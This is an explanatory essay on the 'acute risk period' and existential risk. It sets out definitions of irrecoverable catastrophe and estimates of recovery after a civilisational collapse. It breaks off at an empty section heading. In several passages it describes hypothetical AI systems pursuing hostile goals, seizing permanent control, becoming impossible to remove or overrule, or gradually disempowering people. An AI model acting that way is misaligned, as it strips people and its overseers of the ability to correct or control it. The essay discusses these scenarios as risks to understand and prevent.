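# The end of the acute risk period: what it means and how a world might reach a state where irrecoverable catastrophes are unlikely

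## What is the acute risk period, and what would it mean for it to end?

The acute risk period is the stretch of history in which humanity can destroy itself, or permanently lose its future, within a short time. The phrase comes from people who work on the dangers of advanced AI, though the idea is older and also covers nuclear war and engineered disease. They are interested in it because it might end. If it can, reaching that end is a goal in its own right, which people could share even if they disagree about almost everything they want to happen afterwards.

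The dangers in question are existential risks, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Much of the recent argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. The fear is that an unaligned superintelligence could permanently take control of the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not accept this picture. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they liken AI to electricity and the internet, and object to visions of the future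 that treat it almost as a separate species.

### From Sagan to Amodei

In his May 1978 article for *Smithsonian* magazine, *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued for listening for radio signals from other civilisations. One of his reasons was that a single signal, even before anyone decoded it, would show that a species can live through what he called "technological adolescence". A society even slightly less advanced than ours would have no radio telescopes, so any senders we heard from would probably be far ahead of us. Humanity was still in the middle of its own adolescence, with its nuclear arsenals, national hatreds, shortages and accidental changes to the environment.

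A signal would prove that survival is possible, but it would be weak evidence of how often it happens. Sagan guessed that the galaxy holds about a million technical civilisations, some 300 light years apart on average. A message from a typical neighbour would therefore take three centuries to arrive, and its senders might have perished in the meantime. Coming through adolescence would not necessarily have made them safe for good. When Sagan wrote, astronomers had found no signal, but they had examined fewer than 1,000 stars, roughly a tenth of one percent of the effort he thought necessary. If a thorough search also failed, he thought the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters.

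In *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), an episode of his television series *Cosmos*, Carl Sagan imagined a galactic encyclopedia that gave Earth less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. The figure was a dramatic device with no calculation behind it. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he described planetary civilisations entering a "time of perils", the phrase that stuck, once science gives them immense powers. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass through, while others die. Sagan also noted that the technology that first lets a species wipe itself out also first lets it travel to other worlds, and that both abilities arrive within the same few centuries of a planet's 4.5-billion-year history. A visitor arriving on Earth at a random date would have less than one chance in ten million of landing in that interval.

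Ord opened his first chapter with the passage and built on it. He argues that humanity's power has grown enormously while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and that this gap cannot persist. In his view, people will either act to protect their future over the next few centuries or, in all likelihood, lose it. By 2025 economists also recognised the idea's origins. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, credit it to the philosopher Derek Parfit, Sagan and Ord, and summarise it as a once-in-history period in which civilisation "will secure stability or perish".

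Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed Sagan's older phrase for the title of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). The essay begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would ask the aliens. She answers that she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei thinks humanity is about to enter its own technological adolescence because of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might arrive in only one or two years, and very likely would within a few.

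The adolescence Amodei describes overlaps with the acute risk period but is not the same thing. He sorts the dangers into AI systems acting on hostile goals of their own, people using AI for mass destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. Mass unemployment, for example, would be awful but would not by itself end humanity's prospects. He also imagines thousands of worlds where a species that survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons then faces its "hardest and final challenge" in thinking machines, but he does not show that this challenge would be the final one. The metaphor of adolescence implies that the danger will end, since adolescents who survive become adults, but whether technological danger will end is an open question. The claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay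 there, which writers call the time of perils hypothesis, needs its own arguments.

### MIRI's reasoning, backwards from a good future

Sagan and Amodei describe a passage to get through. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave the end of the passage a specific job to do. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) took a good long-run future as the thing to explain, asked what its likeliest cause would be, and then asked the same about that cause, continuing until it reached something people could work on today. The first three links in that chain are the ones that define the acute risk period. (Five more concern the technology that might end it and who would have to build that technology.)

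The chain starts from an outcome in which humanity works out the best possible long-run future, counting the interests of all sentient beings, and brings it about. MIRI's staff thought that very little could yet be said with confidence about what such a future looks like, and that rushing to lock in one conception of it would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out.

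So humanity first needs a stable period long enough for the people involved to gain the knowledge and abilities the decision requires. MIRI's examples are better judgment and reasoning among decision-makers, and a full solution to alignment for AGI systems that act entirely on their own. Ord's proposal of a "long reflection" is closely related.

The acute risk has to end before a stable period can begin. If AGI carries a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond under time pressure. MIRI expects irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go catastrophically badly under those conditions, so people need to deal with the immediate danger before deciding what the future should be.

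A later post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explains that this list describes what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world", given that things turn out well. The list is not a plan, and MIRI was not itself trying to build AGI. The condition that things turn out well also limits what the argument shows. Even if nineteen in twenty good futures included an early end to the acute risk (a figure chosen only for illustration), most early ends could still lead to mediocre or worse outcomes. The argument supports ending the acute risk as a probable precondition of a good future, which is a much weaker claim than that it reliably leads to one.

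### Why time pressure is the worry

MIRI worries about large decisions that are both hurried and irreversible. People often make large decisions in a hurry and get away with it. Usually someone with time to check a bad decision can catch it in advance, or it can be repaired later. A deadline leaves much less time for checking, and an irreversible decision can't be repaired.

Ord's account of the Soviet submarine B-59 shows how bad the conditions for judgment can get. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a US warship dropped small depth charges as warning shots to force the submarine to the surface. The crew had been hiding underwater for days without radio contact, in heat of 45°C or more, and some had passed out from the carbon dioxide. They did not know whether war had already begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political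 officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. The two officers' agreement would have been enough to launch on any of the three other submarines sent to Cuba, but B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and talked Savitsky into surfacing.

The officers came close to doing something irreversible because they could not check the facts and thought they might lose their only chance to act if they waited. One incident cannot show that hurried decisions usually go wrong, and Arkhipov decided well under the same pressure. Developers and governments would have months or years to decide how to use the first superintelligent systems, and they could talk to each other. They could still feel similar pressure to act before checking the facts if each believes that a rival will move first.

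The time available may be short. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei (2026) observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to powerful AI in his full sense over the same period. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continued, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also might not. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be an ordinary technology, much of this time pressure disappears, as does most of the case for tying the schedule to AGI.

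MIRI's argument is awkward even for people who accept its premise, because whatever ends the acute risk period has to happen during it. Somebody must therefore make at least one enormous decision under the same pressure that MIRI distrusts. MIRI proposes limiting the scope of that decision. The people involved should use AI only for the limited set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks needed to end the danger, and leave the question of humanity's long-run aims alone. This helps if a limited set of tasks is enough to end the danger and the people who carry them out then leave the larger question open.

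### Two senses of the term

In the narrow sense, the acute risk period concerns only AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has described it as the time in which someone could destroy the world soon after learning how to build AGI. It ends when nobody can do that any more, perhaps because people have secured the technology or can reliably stop anyone who misuses it. The period could end in this sense even if large numbers of nuclear weapons still existed.

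The broad sense covers every such danger. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, defines the period as the part of human history in which "it is possible to destroy all of civilization", and gives nuclear war and a runaway AGI as examples. On this definition, the period lasts until humanity is technologically and civilisationally mature and has spread across the stars, so that no single act could destroy everyone. The entry is a stub, so its exact wording should not be relied on too heavily. Read literally, the definition is very demanding. It sets no level of probability, so a world in which destruction was possible but extremely unlikely would still be in the acute period, and a civilisation confined to one planet might never leave it. It also does not address ruin that builds up slowly without being caused by any single act.

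A world could leave the first, narrower period and remain in the second. Imagine that around 2040 a group of governments controls every factory able to make advanced chips, inspects every large data centre, and permits only AI systems that it has good reason to think are aligned. Nobody can build a dangerous AGI, so the narrow period is over. But the permitted systems are very good at biology, and they have taught thousands of laboratories how to design new organisms. A small group at one of these laboratories could now make a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone falls ill, so people may be in more danger than they were in the 2020s. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists the possibility that total risk could rise even after aligned AI arrives, if AI speeds up other hazardous technologies such as bioengineering.

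Whether that world has "ended the acute risk period" depends on which sense the speaker means, and people do switch between senses. Switching partway through an argument can make a proposal that would only stop the misuse of AGI sound like a proposal to make humanity safe.

### Safe for now, safe for good, and good

Even in the broad sense, ending the acute risk period would not amount to what Ord calls existential security, a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Existential security would not guarantee a good future either.

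| State | What it requires | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| End of the acute risk period | Nobody can cause an existential catastrophe within a short time, whether with AGI (narrow sense) or by any single act (broad sense) | Whether the danger comes back, and who holds power in the meantime |
| Existential security | Existential risk is low and stays low, so that the total over all future time is small | What humanity does with its safety |
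| A good future | People work out what is worth having and bring it about | What it would look like, which nobody can yet describe with confidence |

The Cuban Missile Crisis illustrates the difference between the first two rows, because it ended in 1962 but the nuclear arsenals remained. According to a *Book Review* of *The Precipice*, Ord speculates that historians of the far future will see the 1900s and 2000s as one centuries-long Cuban Missile Crisis. Michael Aird's *What is existential security* (2020) quotes Ord's distinction between preserving humanity's potential, which means getting clear of immediate danger, and protecting it, which means changing norms and institutions so that the danger doesn't return. Ord compares the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. The second task is much larger because even a small yearly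 risk, if it never shrinks, adds up to near-certain catastrophe over a long enough future.

Ord thinks people can work on the two tasks in parallel, whereas MIRI puts the immediate danger first. They disagree less than it seems, because MIRI's stable period only requires the risk to stay low while people decide, not full existential security. Fifty years of low risk might be enough for that and still guarantee almost nothing about the next million years, unless people used the time to build more lasting security.

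As for the third row, existential security rules out the worst societies by definition, since Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. A tyranny that ended the acute risk by stopping all dangerous research, and that could never fall, would itself be such a catastrophe. But a civilisation could be secure and still waste most of what it might have achieved. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that this is a live concern for the coming century, because the values that developers build into powerful AI and the design of the first global institutions could largely fix how good the future is without any catastrophe. If this is right, the means people choose to end the acute risk period may settle some of the questions that MIRI wanted to postpone.

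## What counts as an irrecoverable catastrophe?

Nobody can tell whether humanity has left the acute risk period without first deciding which outcomes count as the catastrophe. Almost everyone who writes about existential risk includes early extinction. They disagree about futures in which people survive, and four of these bring out most of the disagreement:

- A war and the famine after it kill 99% of people, leaving roughly 80 million. Civilisation returns after 2,000 years and does as well from then on as it would have done anyway.
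- AI systems run the world. People live long and comfortable lives, but they can never remove the systems or overrule them.
- A dictatorship takes over the whole world and treats most people badly, and nobody can ever overthrow it.
- Humanity has a pleasant and very long future that achieves a tenth of what was possible.

### Definitions built on potential

The simplest definition counts only extinction, so none of the four cases qualifies as a catastrophe under it. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) shows the problem with this definition by describing a totalitarian regime that watches everyone and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last people die. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before.

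In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a wider definition. An existential risk threatens either to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the damage must be permanent, Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as an "endurable" disaster from which humanity could eventually recover. The 99% collapse is also endurable if civilisation recovers.

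*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later revised the wording to specify that the lost potential must be for desirable development, and sorted the ways of losing it into four classes. Humanity might go extinct early. It might stagnate and never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as something close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. It might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them. "Dismally" means that only a small part of the available value can be achieved, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw. One of his examples of a flawed outcome is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.

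Ord treats extinction, unrecoverable collapse and inescapable dystopia, his three forms of lost potential, as ways of getting locked into a bad set of futures. He is deliberately vague about how much potential must be lost, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", and he allows for a remote chance of recovery (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*).

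### Definitions built on expected value

Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe, because it is exactly the kind of thing people should strive to prevent. But if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

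Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the future was worth 100 units in expectation before the takeover, and the regime leaves a 1% chance of getting it back. The takeover then destroys 99 units of expected value, so it is a catastrophe as soon as it happens. If the last chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost too. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

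Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works through about ten candidate definitions and ends up close to this one. She prefers to say that an existential catastrophe brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, and she uses extinction as the measuring stick. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the event in question, *X* the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α the fraction that counts as large. Leaving permanence aside for a moment, *C* is an existential catastrophe if

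$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

The left side is the expected loss of value from the event, and the right side is a fixed fraction, α, of the loss from extinction. Greaves says α could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She adds a permanence condition to exclude cases such as one where a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people within one century and life then returns to normal. That could be as bad as extinction, but it doesn't resemble any of the dangers people in this field worry about.

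*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) describes a future by three features rather than on a single scale: whether humans survive biologically, whether they can sustain or rebuild a civilisation, and whether they have meaningful agency. Agency here means people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. The paper counts the permanent loss of any one feature as an existential endpoint. These endpoints can overlap and occur in any order, so a healthy and prosperous population could still have permanently lost its agency.

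### The four cases

| Definition | 99% die, civilisation returns | Comfort under AI nobody can remove | Permanent world dictatorship | A tenth of what was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 | No | Depends on what the AI does with the future | Yes | Borderline |
| Bostrom, 2013 | No | Depends on what the AI does with the future | Yes | Probably, if nobody can put it right |
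| Ord | No | Depends on how much potential is left | Yes | Only if people are locked into it and a tenth is "very little" |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Depends on the objective odds of recovery | Depends on what the future was worth before | Yes | Depends on what the future was worth before |
| Greaves | Depends on the evidence about recovery at the time | Depends on what the future was worth before | Yes | Depends on what the future was worth before |
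| Sienicki and Sienicki | No | Yes, if the loss of agency is extensive enough | Probably, though a few humans keep control | No, if people keep their capacity and agency |

The two families of definition can classify the 99% collapse differently. Someone looking back from the year 5000 would say that humanity recovered, so nothing permanent happened. Someone judging at the time has only the odds of recovery to go on. If survivors who never rebuild achieve almost nothing by comparison, a collapse with a 40% chance of recovery destroys about 60% of expected value, which is an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not at 90%. The 2,000 lost years barely change this figure, because Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and 2,000 years is two millionths of that. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills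 everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. This conclusion follows from measuring losses against the whole future, and it doesn't make eight billion deaths a minor matter.

Whether comfortable life under irremovable AI counts as an irrecoverable catastrophe depends on whether control matters in itself. On the value-based definitions, control matters only through its effects. Most of the potential value is lost if the AI keeps people content on Earth and leaves the rest of the reachable universe empty, but perhaps very little is lost if it fills the universe with flourishing beings. Greaves says that even replacing humanity altogether with AI that has no feelings of its own need not be an existential catastrophe, if the AI then creates huge numbers of happy beings of some other kind. Sienicki and Sienicki would still record a permanent loss of agency, though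 they admit that calling it existential involves a judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

Even the dictatorship, the easiest case, is slightly awkward for a definition based on agency, because the dictator is human. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be spread among people before humanity as a whole has it.

The definitions differ most on a future a tenth as good as the best possible. Bostrom's 2002 categories refer to an "extremely narrow band" of what is possible and to values realised to a "minuscule degree", and a tenth is perhaps too much for either. His 2013 wording, "a small part", fits better. Under Ord's definition, it matters whether people are stuck at a tenth or choosing it, because a civilisation that could do better at any time still has its potential, even if it never uses it. On the expected-value definitions, the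 answer depends on how good a future people could reasonably expect. An event that lowers the expected value of the future from half of the best possible to a tenth destroys 80% of that value, but if a tenth was all they could expect, no expected value is lost and there is no catastrophe.

### Potential needs a standard of value

Greaves argues that "potential" is less simple than it looks. If it means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys no potential, because the best future is still possible. Strictly, even extinction would destroy none, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore everyone. Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity behaved as well as it could. This definition would exclude many of the scenarios people fear, which are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to behave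 well in them. Greaves concludes that once the definition accounts for the probabilities of better and worse futures, potential amounts to expected value.

Either way, someone has to decide what is valuable. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by the loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". It proposes studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of whether extinction is bad and which societies are good. The objection has force, because the choice of values can reverse the judgment of whether an event is bad. Someone who gives preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness may not think early extinction is bad, and then Greaves's measure no longer picks out terrible events. Greaves acknowledges this and leaves open what should replace it.

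A definition that makes no value judgments seems to cover only extinction. It would leave out a permanent dictatorship, which people with very different values would all want to prevent. Bostrom thinks his stagnation class is also purely descriptive. If so, a small, happy civilisation that chose never to develop advanced technology would, oddly, count as an existential catastrophe whatever its members thought of their lives. Choosing technological maturity as the test already involves a value judgment.

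A more modest answer is to use value-based definitions only where the values are not in serious dispute. Bostrom gives the example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers unused. Nearly everyone would call that a dismal failure. By contrast, people who disagree about population ethics will disagree about whether anything went wrong in the tenth-as-good future. Even agreement doesn't guarantee that people are right. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Everyone might agree on a future that looked like the best possible one but was dismally flawed.

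### How unlikely must recovery be?

Since almost nothing is strictly impossible, "irrecoverable" has to mean that no later effort could realistically restore what was lost. Whether a catastrophe counts as irrecoverable is therefore a matter of probability, and the answer can depend on whose probability estimates are used.

Greaves tests the possible definitions on a story she calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over, a resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that advanced AI has made the regime permanent. If a catastrophe were defined as a change in what people believe about the future, the day the takeover became permanent would not count as one, because nobody outside the circle noticed. Extinction would not count either, because it leaves nobody to revise their beliefs.

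Now suppose that people had put the chance of victory at 90% and then learned the truth. Conditioning, the ordinary way of updating on news, would cut the value they expect from the future to almost nothing, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it is only evidence of one. She proposes counterfactual imaging, which considers only what the discovery would cause, not what it reveals. Finding out about the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery doesn't change the expected value, and this method correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which give the same answer but require an explanation of what the objective chance of a revolution is.

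Sienicki and Sienicki warn, in tension with both accounts, that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date establishes that a collapse is irreversible. A claim of permanence needs a reason why recovery would remain out of reach. The expected-value approach seems better for deciding what to prevent, because a disaster with a 1% chance of recovery deserves nearly as much effort as one with none. The stricter standard is better for people living after the disaster, because calling their situation irrecoverable would mean telling them to stop trying, when even a 1% chance may justify all the effort they can make.

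### Losing the future slowly

Under most of these definitions, a catastrophe is an event, but a slow loss may not include one. Suppose that expected value falls by 3% a year. No single year's loss meets any threshold that Greaves suggests, but half of the value is gone after 23 years and nine tenths after 76. One definition that Greaves considers but does not adopt covers this case, because it compares the outlook at two dates to decide whether a catastrophe occurred between them. By that definition, the 76 years together count as a catastrophe.

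Some slow losses have a decisive moment that comes long before the harm. Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects arrive centuries later. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value, for example through a race to colonise space that rewards whoever spends the most on further colonisation. Bostrom thinks such a process might be impossible to halt once it had begun, so the only chance to prevent it may come before anything looks wrong. Even later there may be no obvious sign of trouble, since, as *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out, some dystopias could arrive with little or no bloodshed or economic damage.

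Two recent papers describe how AI could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over those roles, institutions need people less and lose much of the pressure to serve them. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and loss of trust weaken societies until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

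One reply is that slow processes leave time to respond. People have noticed and reversed bad trends before, and aligned AI systems could warn their users and help them keep control. But people may be unable to stop a trend they know about, because each step may be reasonable for whoever takes it. A company that insists on human managers while its rivals use faster and cheaper AI may go out of business, however good the advice it receives.

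A stronger objection is that disempowerment might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki take gradual disempowerment seriously, but argue that delegation alone does not establish it, since people may keep real decision rights and the ability to replace the systems they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people have traditionally won back power by withholding their labour, taxes or military service, and that AI would make all three unnecessary. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't yet show that people would lose every means of regaining power, and this is the weakest step in the argument. A world could end the acute danger of sudden catastrophe and still be heading towards permanent disempowerment, so the slow routes matter even to someone who thinks they are unlikely.

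### Is surviving enough?

In *Better Futures*, an argument about priorities, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways of improving the long-run future. One is to raise *S*, the probability that we survive this century without a near-total loss of value. The other is to raise *F*, the expected value of the future if we do survive, as a share of the best that is feasible. The expected value of the future is then roughly *S* × *F*.

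He suggests 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, which he describes as close to his own views. Their product is 8% of the best feasible future. Removing the whole 20% risk would raise the product to 10%, as would keeping the risk and raising *F* to 12.5% (0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10). Raising *F* to 100% would bring the product to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times the two points gained by removing the risk.

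The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on MacAskill's low estimate of *F*. Removing a 20% risk multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.25, whatever *F* is. If *F* is 10%, raising it to 12.5% does the same. If *F* is 80%, it would have to rise to 100%, and above 80% no increase would be enough. MacAskill measures *F* against a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and thinks that even a wonderful world by today's standards might fall far short of that. Someone who thinks that a free, prosperous and lasting civilisation would already be close to the best will put *F* much higher and give the comparison little weight.

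The formula also assumes that *S* and *F* are independent, and MacAskill argues that dropping this assumption strengthens his case. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But 95% of the preventable catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, where there is little to save, so removing all the risk would gain less than half a percentage point instead of two. The numbers are invented and the correlation could run the other way, but a correlation in this direction is a real possibility.

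Defenders of the focus on survival can first point out that MacAskill and Bostrom use different definitions. Under MacAskill's *S*, only the loss of nearly all value counts as a failure to survive, so a future permanently limited to a tenth of its potential value counts as survival. By Bostrom's 2013 definition, the same future is probably an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If the limited future is such a catastrophe, following maxipok already means trying to prevent it. This removes some of the disagreement, but only where the shortfall is irreversible and large.

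The more practical reply is that survival may be easier to improve than quality. With MacAskill's numbers, one percentage point of *F* is worth eight percentage points of *S*. Work on survival is still the better choice if raising *S* by a point takes less than an eighth of the resources needed to raise *F* by a point, and it may. A single company or government can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on alignment. Rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of distant space would need broad agreement, perhaps between countries, on questions that few people care about yet. MacAskill concedes that if the case for working on quality fails, this is probably why. But he also guesses that such work is ten to a hundred times more neglected than work on survival, so the easiest gains may still be available.

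Option value is another reason to prioritise survival. Bostrom argues that since people may be badly confused about what is valuable, they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise it and steer towards it later. If people survive this century, they can still raise *F* in the next. MacAskill agrees with much of this. He aims for what he calls viatopia, a state of society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and he expects existential risk to be very low in it. But waiting works only if the important choices stay open, and MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they will over the coming century.

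## Could civilisation recover from a collapse?

Whether a war or pandemic that kills 99% of people is irrecoverable depends mostly on how likely the survivors are to rebuild. Most people who have tried to estimate this think recovery is more likely than not, but few have tried. The most detailed work is a pair of posts by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. In the first, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, she reports spending at most five to ten hours on any one question.

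The word "collapse" covers very different events. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, gives Joseph Tainter's definition, a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Many past societies have collapsed in this sense. Rodriguez uses the word for something much worse, in which nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport and government fail at once and stay down for more than six months. Nothing like that has ever happened, so we have to reason about recovery step by step, from the number of survivors to food, farming and industry.

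### Enough people in enough places

Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and judged how likely each was to lead to human extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
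| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, a worse nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The threshold is so low because, by her estimate, the minimum needed to repopulate the planet may be only 100 to 1,000 people. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

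A death rate of 99.9% falls between her second and third cases. Out of eight billion people, eight million would survive. If every country lost the same share, roughly 1.4 million of them would be in India, 440,000 in South America and 5,000 in New Zealand. Now suppose that the survivors live in *n* groups of equal size, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out whatever happens to the others. The chance that every group dies out is

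$$0.99^n$$

If each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is about 1 in 3,000 with 800 groups of 10,000 people, 45% with 80 groups of 100,000, and 92% with eight groups of a million. Rodriguez isn't worried by the last two figures, because she doesn't believe that groups so large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

The formula depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. If there is a 5% chance that something kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her figures too low. But most disasters affect some regions more than others. In the models of nuclear winter she cites, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5–10°C in the Southern, so farming probably remains possible in New Zealand and Australia.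 She worries more about a case in which only a small region stays habitable and everyone ends up there.

Eight million people would have to multiply a thousandfold to reach eight billion again. At a yearly growth rate *g*, the number of years this takes is

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The population would take about 320 years to recover at 2.2% annual growth, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, and about 700 years at 1%. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021) give 7,000 years for growth of 0.1%, the rate they use for hunter-gatherers.

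Rodriguez treats 1% a year as the growth rate for farming societies, which looks high. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and according to A Happier World, a video series summarising MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the population took two centuries to recover. That implies growth of 0.14% to 0.35% a year, at which a thousandfold increase takes roughly 2,000 to 4,800 years. Survivors with empty farmland and some knowledge of hygiene might do better than medieval Europeans, who suffered repeated outbreaks of plague. They also wouldn't need eight billion people to industrialise, since the world had fewer than one billion when Britain did.

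### Food and farming

How long the leftover food lasts depends on how many people are eating it. Rodriguez estimates in her post that supplies would feed four billion survivors for several months to a year, but in the interview with Wiblin and Harris she said rationed supermarket food and grain would last a week or two. On either estimate, many survivors would starve or die fighting over what was left. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after hurricanes and tsunamis, but those people can expect help to arrive. With 800,000 survivors, the stocks would in theory last for decades, and spoilage would matter more than quantity. A higher death toll leaves more food for each survivor but fewer people with useful skills.

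Stocks only give survivors time to learn to support themselves, and they may fail. The more than 100 trained explorers on the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez points out that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least a tenth of them could carry on without outside supplies. On her assumptions, a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would leave 100,000 to 200,000 working farmers, who could teach their neighbours.

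If farming disappeared, people would probably reinvent it in the right climate. Several regions developed it separately after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Florian Jehn (2024), in Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that moving from hunting and gathering to settled farming typically takes 2,000 years. He is less confident that it would happen again, because modern humans have existed for around 200,000 years and spent most of that time without farming. If the climate prevented earlier farming, that long delay is compatible with people reinventing it in the right climate, and much would depend on the climate after the collapse.

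Rodriguez's second post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (Rodriguez, 2022), is a draft from 2019 and 2020 that she published with a warning that parts of it are probably wrong. She has since become more pessimistic, mainly because she thinks extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years.

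MacAskill is less worried about warming. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes him as expecting frozen land at high latitudes to become usable and temperate regions to emerge "relatively unscathed". But he is asking whether warming could bring down a working civilisation, in which rich countries can pay to adapt. Survivors of a collapse, without trade or modern plant breeding, would find the same warming harder to live with.

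### Restarting industry

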